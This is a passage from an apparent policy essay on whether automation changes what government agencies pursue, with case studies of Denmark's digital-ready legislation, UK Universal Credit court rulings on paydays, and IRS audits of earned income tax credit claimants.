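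Researchers can also try to infer an agency's weights from its decisions. McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, did this for the California Division of Highways, using the freeway routes it selected. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, show why such work needs a measure of benefits as well as a record of decisions. The Mexican anti-poverty programme PROGRESA gave priority to indigenous households, but those households also gained more from the programme. Once the researchers accounted for this, they found that the programme had not given indigenous households a higher weight. For a benefits agency, researchers would need to know how much good a comparison and a visit each do, before and after automation, and this may be harder to measure for visits.

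A path for w that fits an agency's accounts is weak evidence by itself that the agency's goals have changed. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) proved in *Prices versus preferences* that allowing people's taste for just one good to change over time can explain almost any record of prices and purchases. They looked for the smallest change in taste that would explain the fall in British smoking between 1980 and 2000, and found that higher prices alone could not explain it in any of the groups they studied. Surveys also suggested why tastes had changed. Between 1984 and 1996, the proportion of highly educated people who believed that smoking caused heart disease rose from 45.2 to 83.3 per cent. An agency's budget requests and court filings could supply similar outside evidence about its goals.

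### Multitask incentives with fixed preferences

A well-known economic theory explains how measurable work crowds out other work without anyone's goals changing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a principal who hires an agent to do several tasks. In its main model, the agent's personal cost depends only on the total attention they give to all the tasks. Paying more for one task therefore draws attention away from the others, which the paper calls a "reallocation of attention".

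Their first proposition concerns a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure care and attention to detail, and without some care the job is worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a commission on measured performance, and they prove that the best one has no commission, even if the builder does not mind risk. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to put all their attention into speed. With a fixed wage, the builder is still willing to work up to a certain point and does not mind how they divide that effort, so they will divide it as the homeowner wishes. The result depends on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus.

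The homeowner in this proof wants the same things throughout. The benefits to the principal and the costs to the agent are fixed, and the agent chooses only once how to divide their effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest an extension in which people learn from past performance how difficult the work is, not what they value. In this theory, a principal who sees careless work still dislikes it and has a reason to change the contract. In the drifting agency, the managers who would have to notice the missing home visits have come to care less about those visits, so they have less reason to correct anything.

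The two processes can easily occur together. A legislature that pays an agency for each completed check may get too many payroll comparisons while still wanting home visits, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory covers that case. If the legislature then starts to judge the agency by the number of comparisons, the legislature's own weights have begun to change.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer who can divide the work freely should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to someone else. Strong rewards for the first worker then do not pull attention away from the second worker's tasks. A benefits agency could apply this remedy by creating a separate unit for home visits. With its own budget of 50, that unit would keep making five visits a year whatever happened to payroll comparisons, as long as the people who set its budget still thought the visits were worth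 half the money.

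## Writing law so that computers can apply it: Denmark

In the worked model, the legislature's mandate stayed fixed while the agency's managers drifted away from it. But legislators can also change the mandate by wording it to suit the software. Denmark has done this openly since July 2018, under a policy called digital-ready legislation. If the new wording changes whom a law helps, an auditor who compares the agency with its mandate will find nothing wrong, because the mandate has changed too.

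### The agreement of January 2018

All the parties in the Danish parliament, the Folketing, agreed on the policy on 16 January 2018. In the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Agreement on digital-ready legislation*, they complained that exceptions and vague concepts made it hard for citizens to know which rules applied to them. Several public IT projects had also run late and over budget because the laws behind them took too little account of implementation. From 1 July 2018, new laws were supposed to follow seven principles: have simple and clear rules, support digital communication, allow automated case processing, share concepts and data across authorities, keep data secure, use existing public IT infrastructure, and let authorities check for fraud and errors by computer.

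The third principle, on automated processing, is that ministries should generally use objective criteria. Røhl, Plesner and Motzfeldt (2025), in *Digitaliseringsklar lovgivning i Danmark*, give the example of writing "more than 250 calendar days a year" instead of "most of the year". This changes the meaning, because 200 days is already most of a year. Someone with 200 days would probably qualify under the vague wording but not under the precise one. Drafters could have kept the meaning by choosing 183 days, but a precise rule requires someone to pick a number, and that choice can change who qualifies.

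The fourth principle goes further. If a public register already holds data that support a legal concept, drafters should reword the law so that authorities can use those data. If no register does, they should consider a similar concept for which data exist. For instance, a law about couples who share a household might become a law about couples registered at the same address. This is very close to Winner's definition of reverse adaptation, since the available means help determine what the law is about. Still, a register can be a good proxy, and a legislature that understands the trade-off may reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy.

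As safeguards, the parties wrote that technology is "not an objective in itself" and that ministries should use objective rules only where they make sense and "no professional discretion is required". They hoped that automating simple cases would give specialists more time for hard ones, such as those about a child's welfare. Ministries also have to consider whether a law needs a residual category for people who do not fit its main criteria, and whether automation would make casework worse.

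The official guidance somewhat weakens the protection for discretion. According to Røhl and colleagues, it encourages ministries that need discretion to look for parts of the casework that they could still turn into objective rules, for example by analysing past decisions. But the whole policy has little legal force. A law that does not follow the principles is still valid, and Røhl and colleagues know of no ministry that has faced sanctions for a poor assessment. The secretariat that advises the ministries has had only four or five full-time staff.

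Denmark was among the first countries with such a policy. Røhl and colleagues mention similar ideas in Norway and New Zealand, and the European Commission now promotes "digital-ready policies", though these similarities do not show that anyone copied Denmark. Some of this work is called "rules as code", which usually means that officials write both the legal text and a version of it that a computer can run. The Danish agreement asks only for legal wording that a programmer could translate into code.

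### How far ministries followed the principles

The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) found a sharp rise in compliance. Of the bills that ministries sent to the secretariat, 9 per cent complied with the principle on automated processing in the 2018–19 session and 31 per cent did the next year. The secretariat considered the principle relevant to 46 and 52 per cent of bills in those years, so compliance among the relevant bills rose from about a fifth to about three-fifths, assuming that only those bills could comply. Compliance with the fourth principle, on shared concepts and data, rose from 14 to 26 per cent of all the bills.

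The agency's own secretariat compiled these figures, which cover only 118 bills in the first year and 100 in the second. They also don't measure how many laws replaced discretion with a fixed rule, because following the principle includes considering whether there are reasons against objective criteria.

Other results suggest that the policy had less influence. In 2019–20 only one bill in ten reached the secretariat by the deadline, six weeks before public consultation, compared with 22 per cent a year earlier. The agency partly blamed the June 2019 election. Senior officials said that politicians had often settled the main points before anyone drafted a bill, which left little room for the principles. Ministries had also done little to revise older laws, and 63 per cent of the senior officials interviewed said that their ministry had not systematically assessed them at all. (Judging by the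 percentages, the agency interviewed only about eight such officials.)

One of the evaluation's success stories shows how a law can change to suit a machine. In 2019, new rules extended low-emission zones in Danish cities to many more vehicles. The police could not check them all by hand, so a new law allowed cameras to read number plates and compare them with the vehicle register. This identifies the vehicle and its owner but not necessarily the driver. The law therefore made the owner liable unless the driver accepted responsibility. Parliament's main goal was still cleaner air, but a lower-level aim changed, since the fine now goes by default to the owner, who may not have been driving.

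### The early pension

The early pension is a harder test because legislators wanted it to be easy to automate from the start. It began as a campaign promise by the Social Democrats, then in opposition. According to *Early retirement for worn-out workers* (Kvist 2019), the party wanted people to have a right to the pension, based on objective criteria, if their ability to work had declined significantly after a long working life. People who narrowly missed the criteria but were just as worn out could still get it after a medical test.

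The party made Arne Juhl, a brewery worker with bad knees who had started work at 16, the face of the campaign, and Danes still call the scheme the "Arne pension". After the Social Democrats won the election, the new government proposed letting people with at least 42 years of work by the age of 61 retire one to three years early. They would not need a doctor's certificate, according to the Nordic Labour Journal's *Danish state pension reform aims to help worn-out workers*. Regeringen's *Aftale om en ny ret til tidlig pension* (2020), the government's agreement with three other parties that October, describes the pension as a dignified exit for people with many years in the labour market. In 2022, the resulting law gave one, two or three years of early pension for 42, 43 or 44 years of work by the age of 61.

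The parties agreed that people should apply online and that administration should be as automated as possible. Røhl and colleagues examined three parts of the scheme and found that each conflicted with the principles.

Calculating years worked was meant to be simple and objective, but it became very complicated. For most periods, the law measures work by contributions to ATP, a compulsory supplementary pension. Between 1978 and 1992, an adult who paid two-thirds of a full year's contribution earned a full year of credit, and one who paid a third earned half a year. Other fractions apply to other periods and to 16- and 17-year-olds. Separate rules cover work without contributions, including work abroad, apprenticeships, self-employment and parental leave. An executive order adds another 64 sections.

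Even Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays the pension, struggled with these rules. In 2023 the national appeals board published a decision on five complaints and corrected the agency's reading of the rules in all five. In one case, the agency had converted income from late 1977 into working time at 36.21 kroner when the correct rate was 32.84. Røhl and colleagues attribute the complexity to applicants' working lives, which varied too much for a simple rule to cover everyone the politicians wanted to help.

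The second problem was the data. Far more applicants than expected needed records from the Danish National Archives, where staff generally had to search for them manually. An old tax statement might not show whether an income came from wages or benefits. The archives also could not legally put pension applicants ahead of other people, even though a delayed application could postpone the start of the pension. In November 2021, less than a year after the original law came into force, parliament passed another law that gave these applicants priority and set aside 12.1 million kroner for the work.

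The third problem concerned people who earned money while receiving the pension. ATP, which also administers the scheme, wanted to deduct income in the month it was taxed, because the national income register always shows that month. The ministry agreed but did not correct the explanatory notes to its bill, which still referred to the month the person earned the money. Officials later concluded that they could not disregard the notes. Udbetaling Danmark can therefore only guess at first which month the money was earned in, so the automatic payment is provisional. Haste probably contributed, since the government introduced the bill on 18 November 2020, the day the two-week public consultation ended.

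On the documentation test, the law was a real change from the campaign proposal. The proposal was for workers who had already lost much of their ability to work, while the law bases eligibility on how long someone has worked. But a campaign proposal is not a mandate, and parties often change their promises when they negotiate.

The attribution test gives little support to technology as the cause. The Social Democrats promised objective criteria because they wanted a right that did not depend on a personal assessment. That demand had an obvious political source, since Denmark had been phasing out an older rights-based scheme since 2011 and its replacement required people to prove need. The party may have picked up the language of objective criteria from the agreement on digital-ready legislation, which it had signed a year before its pension proposal. But legislators who wanted a criterion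 that computers could easily apply would hardly have chosen one that requires records of teenagers' jobs in the 1970s. The decision to count years of work probably did not come from the registers, although they influenced how the law counts a year.

Parliament also kept the criterion when automation failed. It could have switched to something easier to find in the registers, but it paid archivists to search for old records instead. This counts against reverse adaptation, because legislators kept their goal and gave up some of the automation.

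The government has since come to treat the low number of recipients as a problem to correct, though for reasons unrelated to software. Jyllands-Posten's *Regeringen vil øge Arne-pensionen med betragteligt beløb* (2026) reported that in 2025 ministries had cut their forecast for 2030 from 13,100 recipients to 6,800. To get more people to use the scheme, the government will raise the pension by 3,162 kroner a month from January 2027 under its budget deal, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Finanslov giver flere penge til folkepensionister og folk på Arnepension* (2026). By early December 2026, applications had risen by about 60 per cent, and in B.T.'s *Flere søger ret til Arne-pension efter løfte om højere ydelse* (2026) the employment minister said that people could now retire before they were completely worn down.

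### Public debt and the failure of EFI

Debt collection is a better candidate for reverse adaptation because here the government said it was changing the law for the sake of a computer system. In 2005 it decided to put the collection of 490 types of public debt, from unpaid taxes to parking fines, under the tax authority, SKAT. EFI, the system meant to handle them all, went live in 2013 together with a second application, DMI.

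Accenture's *Overlay Report* (2015), written for the tax ministry, describes the plan as fully automated collection with very little manual work. Each type of debt had its own legislation on interest, processing and collection. The developers concentrated on "the simple path", the usual route for a case with no data errors, and did not equip the system for the many cases that leave it. EFI had about 1,000 errors after its launch, and the number had not fallen significantly two years later. According to Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office, SKAT moved 80 per cent of its collection resources to fixing these problems in September 2014. SKAT stopped all automatic collection a year later. Rigsrevisionen's *The development of a new tax recovery system (PSRM)* (2019) reports that unpaid public debt had reached about 118 billion kroner by the end of 2018.

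The government bought a standard American system, PSRM, to replace EFI and began to change the rules that the new system would have to apply. In a bill from February 2017, published by the Folketinget, it blamed EFI's failure partly on the large number of special rules and called simplification absolutely crucial for the new system. The changes it described included the following:

| Rule | Before | After |
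|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates for interest on a debt | Up to 365 a year, one for each day's interest | 12 a year |
| Interest rate | Different rates for some debts | One rate for as many debts as possible |
| Separate deductions from wages | A special 50-kroner limit and a special order for paying off debts | No special limit or order |
| Collection methods | Some methods unavailable for some debts | All methods for as many debts as possible |

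Most of these changes are technical. It makes little difference to anybody if interest expires at most about a month later. A few changes matter more to debtors. For example, if a creditor had claimed too much by mistake, the authority could put the surplus toward the person's other debts without paying compensation for lost interest. The bill also included a change that could help debtors, which allowed the authority to pay small surpluses back to them when it could not easily move the money between the old system and the new one.

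The rules on time limits changed more. Public debts in Denmark normally expire after a set period, which protects people from very old claims. Parliament suspended expiry in November 2015 so that debts would not lapse while SKAT had almost no working system. According to a funding document from the Folketinget, when the government reported that it had finished developing PSRM, it was still running DMI alongside the new system, and parliament had extended the suspension to 2024. Some debtors therefore lost this protection for years because the state's software did not work.

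Another law allowed the tax ministry to apply standard assumptions to debts whose recorded data were in reasonable doubt. In its evaluation, the Danish Agency for Digital Government called this a good example of the fourth principle. It argued that the alternatives were to give up a considerable amount of money or to review data on several million debts by hand, which would have cost too much. This argument is serious, but it uses a principle about reusing good data to justify relying on doubtful data, and the debtor may bear the risk of a wrong assumption.

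This case is well documented because the bills record both the old rules and the reasons for changing them. The ministry was responsible for recovering public debts before EFI and still is, so the main goal stayed the same. But the law changed how much weight it gave to protections that got in the way, such as expiry dates and the accuracy of individual claims. This was a change in lower-level goals, and for time limits it went well beyond a new way of pursuing the same end.

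Software is a strong explanation for many of these changes, although other causes contributed. The single interest rate was part of a separate deal to abolish an electricity levy, and the government expected it to raise about 100 million kroner a year. It is also unclear how far complicated law was to blame for EFI. Accenture found that the rules made the system complex, but also that nobody had fully written down what it was supposed to do or tested it from end to end, and that it barely checked incoming data. Better engineers might have coped with more of the old law. In *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (Bødskov, 2019), a speech introducing another simplification bill, the tax minister concluded more simply that it is extremely difficult to fit a new IT system to complex and extensive legislation.

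Ministers also kept pursuing automated collection after EFI failed and was closed. They could have aimed for more manual work, but they agreed that the law should allow IT to support most collection. This may be persistence in the sense of the third test, or it may just reflect the number of claims, since the two old systems held more than 30 million and no government could hire enough people to handle them individually. The Local's *Denmark uses new method to collect debt from public* (2023) reports that the debt collection agency later credited PSRM with the 12.6 billion kroner it collected in 2022. The amount recovered doesn't show whether the agency treated debtors as fairly as the old rules required.

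### Fixed rules and individual judgement

The best argument for digital-ready laws is that discretion has drawbacks too. Two officials may treat the same case differently, and a claimant who faces a vague rule cannot easily tell whether a refusal is wrong. Fixed rules also let authorities act quickly. In August 2020, parliament decided to pay 1,000 kroner to everyone who had received certain public benefits that April. According to the Danish Agency for Digital Government, the authorities used registers to pay about 2.2 million people automatically, and anyone the registers had missed could apply. Individual assessments would only have delayed the payments. Supporters of the early pension could also argue that someone who has done 44 years of hard work should not have to prove to a doctor that he is worn out.

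The main objection is that a clear rule can give the wrong result for a particular person. The Danish jurist Viggo Bentzon wrote in 1914 that law always involves a conflict between regularity and attention to the individual, and Røhl and colleagues see the early pension as a new instance of it. In 2018 one of them, Ursula Plesner, published an article on digital-ready legislation with Lise Justesen, whose title translates as "From discretion to algorithm". Making a law more precise moves some of the discretion to drafters and programmers, who exercise it in advance, without seeing the person affected.

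In the Nordic Labour Journal, Jan Hansen called the early pension a good idea but said he knew physically worn-out craftsmen who had not worked long enough to qualify. The think tank Kraka, which also criticised the scheme, found no clear link between a long career and a short retirement, and recommended that health professionals help decide who could retire early. The employers' confederation agreed and thought a scheme restricted to people with a documented need would cost a fraction as much. If they are right, years of work are a poor measure of who is worn out, whether a computer or an official counts them.

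Denmark did keep an individual test, but in a separate scheme. In May 2019, before the election, the previous government and its partners had agreed on a "senior pension" for worn-out people, with their capacity to work judged against their latest job (Beskæftigelsesministeriet, *Aftale om ret til seniorpension for nedslidte*, 2019). Applicants need 20 to 25 years of full-time work and a lasting inability to work more than 15 hours a week, according to a fact sheet from borger.dk (2026), the government's website for citizens. Some of the craftsmen Hansen had in mind could qualify, but a carpenter with 35 years of work and bad knees who can still manage 20 hours a week would get neither pension.

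## Defending a rule because the software depends on it: Universal Credit

Denmark rewrote laws in advance so that computers could apply them. The British government defended a Universal Credit rule after it had built the software, even though the rule had results that no minister had asked for. Universal Credit is a benefit for people with low incomes, in or out of work, that began replacing many older benefits in 2013.

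### How a weekend changes the award

Universal Credit works in monthly assessment periods. The first begins on the day a person becomes entitled, normally the day they claim, and later ones begin on the same day of each month. The award starts from a maximum amount, which depends on needs such as rent and children, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) deducts part of the household's earnings from it. Parents, and people whose health limits their work, can earn a certain sum, called the work allowance, before the deduction starts. In 2018 the DWP deducted 63 pence for every pound above it.

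Most employers report wages to the tax authority, HMRC, when they pay them, and HMRC passes the figures to the DWP. A computer calculates the award, which the DWP pays within seven days of the end of the period. The regulations base earnings on "the actual amounts received in that period", regardless of when the person did the work.

Four working single mothers challenged the results in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), a Court of Appeal case. Lady Justice Rose set out the 2018 calendar for someone who is paid on the last day of the month and whose assessment periods start on that day. The May wage arrived on 31 May. Since 30 June was a Saturday, the employer paid the June wage on Friday 29 June, so both wages fell in the period from 31 May to 29 June. The next period ended on 30 July, a day before the next payday, and contained no wage.

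Suppose this claimant earns £800 a month and has a maximum award of £1,000. The work allowance is £192, the judgment's 2018 figure for a single parent who gets help with rent.

| Assessment period | Wages counted | Deduction | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary period | £800 | £383.04 | £616.96 |
| 31 May to 29 June | £1,600 | £887.04 | £112.96 |
| 30 June to 30 July | £0 | £0 | £1,000.00 |

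Two ordinary periods would have paid £1,233.92, but these two pay £1,112.96. The missing £120.96 is 63 per cent of a work allowance that she could not use because she had no wage to set it against. Four periods in 2018 had no wage, so she would have lost about £484 over the year. She would also have had trouble budgeting, because the £112.96 that arrives in early July has to last, together with the wage from 29 June, until 31 July.

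Someone with the same job and children would have lost nothing if they had applied in the middle of the month. One of the four women, Claire Woods, had a sister in that position.

### Johnson: a rule that nobody had chosen

Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, applied on 31 August 2017, the day before she started work. Nobody at the jobcentre told her that the date might affect how much she received. Woods was reluctant to accept a promotion because receiving the higher wage twice in one period would have reduced her award to zero. She also put off a career in the National Health Service, which pays on the last working day of the month, and took secretarial work at a livestock auction that was willing to pay her in the first week. The judges heard that the problem might affect 85,000 claimants.

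In January 2019, a lower court had found for the women. It reasoned that because the regulations only required earnings to be "based on" the amounts received, the DWP could move a wage to the month it belonged to. The Court of Appeal rejected this reading "with some reluctance". Under it, officials would have had to decide which month each payment belonged to, even when a builder was paid before or after a job or a salesperson got a bonus for six months' work. The need for automation helped determine what the law meant, because Lady Justice Rose thought the regulations were worded to avoid such decisions so that a computer could do the calculation.

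The remaining question was whether it was rational to refuse these claimants an exception. The DWP's barrister accepted that the effect on them was arbitrary and that no policy required it. He argued that the rules needed to be simple and that changing the system would be expensive. Automation cut administrative costs and let awards respond quickly to changes in people's lives. The software had cost £1.3 billion by September 2018 and needed another £1 billion. One official said that a calculator able to alter assessment periods would cost at least many hundreds of millions of pounds more. Another said a solution would cost at least about £7.35 million, excluding savings lost through delay. Correcting a claim by hand would take an official an hour and a half.

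The DWP also argued that the women had not really lost a work allowance, because they received as much as the system was designed to give them. This argument comes close to what Winner meant by reverse adaptation, since it uses the system's output to define what claimants ought to get. Lady Justice Rose rejected the argument. The allowance was meant to help with monthly household costs, and those costs did not fall when a month ended on a weekend.

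She did not believe the software was so hard to change. Weekends and bank holidays are predictable, and a program could recognise two similar wages and move the second into the next period. The DWP had already amended the regulations several times "without fatally upsetting the computer". Its own papers also undermined its case. In early 2012, officials were worried that claimants might manipulate their pay, and they assured a minister that the system could flag large changes in earnings for investigation. Nothing in the papers showed that anyone had told ministers about early paydays or that ministers had decided to ignore the issue. All three judges concluded that no reasonable minister would have refused to solve the problem.

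### Pantellerisco: a rule that ministers had chosen

Sharon Pantellerisco worked sixteen hours a week as a carer for her grandmother, at the minimum wage of £8.21 an hour, and her employer paid her every four weeks. Her Universal Credit award was subject to the benefit cap, a limit on a household's total benefits. The DWP lifts the cap in any monthly period when a claimant earns at least the equivalent of sixteen hours a week at the minimum wage, which in her case was about £569 a month. Because four weeks' pay was £525, she missed the threshold by £44 in eleven periods out of twelve and lost about £490 in benefit each time. She met it in the twelfth period, which included two paydays.

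The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that had also represented three of the women in Johnson, started proceedings in September 2019, according to its *Universal credit, benefit cap and those paid 4 weekly*. The High Court found for Pantellerisco in July 2020. The judge thought the difficulty of automating a solution had largely disappeared, because employers already told HMRC how often they paid each worker.

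The government won *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021) in the Court of Appeal. The DWP now said less about the price of software and more about the structure of the benefit. A policy official, Carol Krahé, called the monthly calculation a "cornerstone". She said that automation based on actual receipts removed errors, possible fraud and complicated rules for assigning income to periods. Even if the DWP knew that a claimant was paid every four weeks, it would still have to treat her as having received money that had not arrived, which would be harder for people with several jobs or changing hours.

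Lord Justice Underhill, who had sat in both cases, called the similarity between them superficial. Johnson was paid monthly, as the scheme intended, and her wage fell in the wrong period only because of when banks were open. Correcting that would bring the calculation closer to the scheme's principle. Pantellerisco's pay cycle did not match the assessment period at all. Ministers had deliberately chosen both the monthly period and a threshold based on money received, and Parliament had approved the regulations. A court could not call it irrational to keep to these choices when the DWP had plausible concerns about departing from them.

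The size of the loss did not decide the cases. Pantellerisco was losing more than £5,000 a year, about ten times as much as the claimant in the worked example. The DWP had not foreseen the effect on people in Pantellerisco's position, just as it had not foreseen early paydays, but Underhill held that it could rely on reasons it had worked out later. He accepted that ministers may choose a general rule without anticipating all its effects. That is reasonable for a scheme of this size, but it means a defensible general rule can protect a particular result that nobody considered.

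### How the cost of change protects a rule

Officials chose monthly periods and actual receipts for general reasons, and programmers built the calculation around them. The effects on people with particular paydays became a public issue only after claims had begun. At the design stage, ministers could have compared two rules on their merits. By the time of the court cases, anyone proposing an alternative also had to justify the expense, delay and risk of changing a working system, while defenders of the existing rule did not have to justify it afresh.

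An agency whose goals have not changed can reasonably keep a slightly harmful rule if replacing it would cost more than the harm. But it should count only the costs that a change would add. That excludes the £1.3 billion the DWP had already spent on software, which was gone whichever rule it used. If all 85,000 claimants lost £484 a year, their combined loss would have been about £41 million a year, though many would probably have lost less. A correction for £7.35 million would have been cheap by comparison, while one for several hundred million pounds would have been much harder to justify. The case for keeping the rule therefore depended on the estimated cost of changing it, and the estimates came from the DWP, which wanted to keep the rule.

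Winner noticed the same advantage in organisations that control the information about their own needs. The DWP's barrister warned the judges in Johnson that a solution that looked sensible might have a defect he and his advisers could not immediately identify. The warning may have been true, but an outsider could never disprove it. Lady Justice Rose was willing to reject it because the problem was narrow and the calendar was simple. In Pantellerisco, the Court of Appeal gave its lack of technical knowledge as a reason for leaving the decision to the minister.

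The regulations required the double counting in Johnson, so a clerk working by hand would have reached the same result. Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* is therefore only partly right to describe it as an arbitrary consequence of the computer system's design. The software mattered more as a reason for not correcting the rule, because the DWP said that its calculator would need rebuilding, whereas clerks would have needed only a new instruction.

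### The case for a uniform rule

The DWP's best argument is about scale. It expected Universal Credit to serve about 6.5 million households, roughly half of them in work. If only one in ten of those working households needed 90 minutes of an official's time each month, the DWP would need more than 3,000 full-time staff to provide it. Payments would probably also arrive later, and officials would disagree about which month a bonus or a builder's deposit belonged to. A rule that counts money when it arrives is easy to check and applies the same standard to everyone. Underhill said in Johnson that any workable scheme needs firm rules of this kind, whether or not it is computerised.

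This is a strong argument against judging every payment individually, which the lower court's reading in Johnson might have led to. It is weaker against a precise exception, because software can apply an exception to millions of people as uniformly as the main rule. The four-weekly case falls between the two. CPAG proposed averaging earnings, as the DWP already did when deciding whether someone with a job had to look for more work. But officials did that averaging by hand, so extending it would have meant more manual work or new software.

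### Did the department's goal shift?

The benefit cap provides better evidence than the paydays on the documentation test. Working Tax Credit, an older benefit, had a threshold with a similar purpose, but it was based on hours worked, whereas Universal Credit's is based on earnings received. One of Krahé's six reasons for the change was that payroll data allowed an automatic calculation, while the new system was not designed to collect hours. When the High Court judge wrote that the DWP treated Pantellerisco as if she were not working enough, Underhill corrected him, saying that the threshold was deliberately about receiving enough. The government still wanted to encourage work, but it had changed what counted as enough work, partly to suit the data it had.

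In both cases the computer applied the regulations as they stood, but software can also fail to do so. CPAG's *You Reap What You Code* (2023), a study of Universal Credit and the rule of law, found that the digital system did not deliver some of what claimants were legally entitled to. A parliamentary group discussed the study in March 2024 (Bingham Centre, 2024). Such gaps mean that an agency is not doing what its mandate requires, but they could result from unfinished work as easily as from a change in what officials value.

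The attribution test gives a mixed result. Politics explains the cap, and it explains the monthly period well, since ministers wanted claimants to budget by the month as most employees do. The decision to count receipts instead of hours was partly due to the payroll data, but Krahé also gives other reasons, including letting people with higher wages work fewer hours. In Johnson, politics explains very little, because the government admitted that the effect served no policy. The most obvious reason for defending the rule is the cost of changing the software, but the rule also saved the government money, and a department short of funds might have been slow to correct it on any system.

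The DWP did not persist in defending its rule after the Johnson judgment, which counts against a goal shift. Three days after the judgment, in the House of Commons' *Universal Credit* (2020) debate, the minister Will Quince said that the DWP would not appeal. In November 2020, new regulations allowed the department to move a monthly wage into a different assessment period. Officials who had come to value the old rule would presumably have fought harder for it. The DWP did fight for the four-weekly rule, appealing when it lost in the High Court, and its victory in Pantellerisco affected other claimants. In *Secretary of State for Work & Pensions v SM*, which had waited for that ruling, the Upper Tribunal set aside a lower tribunal's decision and dismissed the claimant's original appeal against the DWP. Yet the DWP had also told the judges that it was considering reforms for people on other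 pay cycles, so its success in court does not prove that it wanted the result it was defending.

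## Auditing the taxpayers who are cheapest to audit: the United States

The Department for Work and Pensions cited the cost of new software to defend its rule on earnings. In 2019 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also cited cost as its reason for auditing poor working families about as often as the richest 1 per cent of taxpayers. The IRS later received extra enforcement money, which then ran out, so its records show what it did when cost was less of an obstacle.

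### Audits by letter and audits in person

Americans report their own income and tax, and the IRS audits a small fraction of their returns. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS has used statistical models since the 1970s to find the people most likely to have reported too little. Simple rules also flag some returns, and a few cases come from tips. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) adds that some audit programmes rank returns by all the errors they might contain, while others look for only one kind. The IRS also audits a random sample of returns almost line by line. Researchers depend on this sample because ordinary audits only reveal errors among people the IRS already suspected.

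In an audit by letter, the IRS asks the taxpayer to document a small number of items. If no reply arrives by the deadline, it generally disallows the claim. In a field audit, an examiner usually meets the taxpayer in person and may look into a business's accounts or several sources of income. Black and colleagues estimated costs from examiners' hours and pay, and found that audits of the top tenth of earners may cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. The IRS closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025, 81 per cent of them by letter, according to its Data Book.

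The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is particularly well suited to audits by letter. It supplements the earnings of low- and moderate-income workers, mainly those with children, and the IRS pays it even to people who owe no income tax. For 2021 the maximum credit ranged from $1,502 to $6,728, depending largely on the number of children. Whether a child qualifies depends on complicated rules about family relationships and where the child lived, according to *Trends of IRS Audit Rates and Results for Individual Taxpayers by Income* (2022) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS can ask for school or medical records by mail and hold the refund until they arrive. It also largely automates the selection of EITC claims for audit, and an average EITC audit takes five hours, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address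 Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*.

### The 2019 explanation

In May 2019, ProPublica reported that the IRS was auditing poor Americans at about the same rate as the top 1 per cent. Between 2011 and 2018, the audit rate for recipients of the earned income tax credit (EITC) had fallen from 2.1 to 1.4 per cent, while the rate for people with incomes of at least $500,000 had fallen from 8 to 1.6 per cent. Senator Ron Wyden had already asked the IRS commissioner, Charles Rettig, for a plan to correct the imbalance.

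Rettig replied in September, and ProPublica's *IRS* reported the following month that he called EITC audits "the most efficient use of available IRS examination resources". Relatively junior employees could do them by mail, while audits of the rich took many hours from senior examiners, who were leaving faster than others. The IRS agreed it would be good to audit more wealthy people, but said it could not until Congress restored its funding.

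Wyden (2019), in *Wyden Pushes IRS to Increase High-Income Taxpayer Audits*, called this answer unacceptable and asked for a plan to move existing resources. He also questioned what the cheap audits achieved. He cited IRS research showing that up to 80 per cent of audited recipients lost the credit because mail went undelivered or because they replied insufficiently or not at all. Only 15 per cent of the audits confirmed that someone was ineligible.

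This weakens the claim that these audits are efficient. GAO found that EITC audits produced more recommended tax per hour than audits of any income group except the very highest. But recommended tax is a proxy for the tax people owe, and it includes credits the IRS withheld from people who never opened its letter. The same research found that for each dollar of credit audited, people claimed 63 to 73 cents less in later years. Wyden took this to mean that eligible families had been frightened off claiming the credit, though some may have learned that they did not qualify.

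The claim that the poor and the rich were audited at similar rates also depends on the income cutoffs used. The IRS has published the following audit rates, by the year the income was earned. The 2022 rates may still rise.

| Income reported | 2015 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 to $25,000 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $50,000 to $75,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $200,000 to $500,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
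| $500,000 to $1 million | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| $1 million to $5 million | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| $10 million or more | 9.5 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Any income, audited over an EITC claim | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

People with at least $10 million were always audited far more often than EITC claimants, but a middle-income family earning $60,000 was less likely to be audited than one claiming the credit. In 2020 the Treasury ordered the IRS to audit 8 per cent of high-income taxpayers, and the agency began a project aimed at them.

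### What the model is told to predict

Elzayn and colleagues studied whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. They used about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mostly for tax year 2014, plus nearly 72,000 random audits. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and checked their method on people whose race was known from other records. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The result is a range because the race estimates are imperfect.

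Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, but that explains only part of the gap in audit rates. Among people who claimed it, the IRS still audited Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as other claimants. Black claimants had not underreported more tax overall, and the gap appeared even between claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

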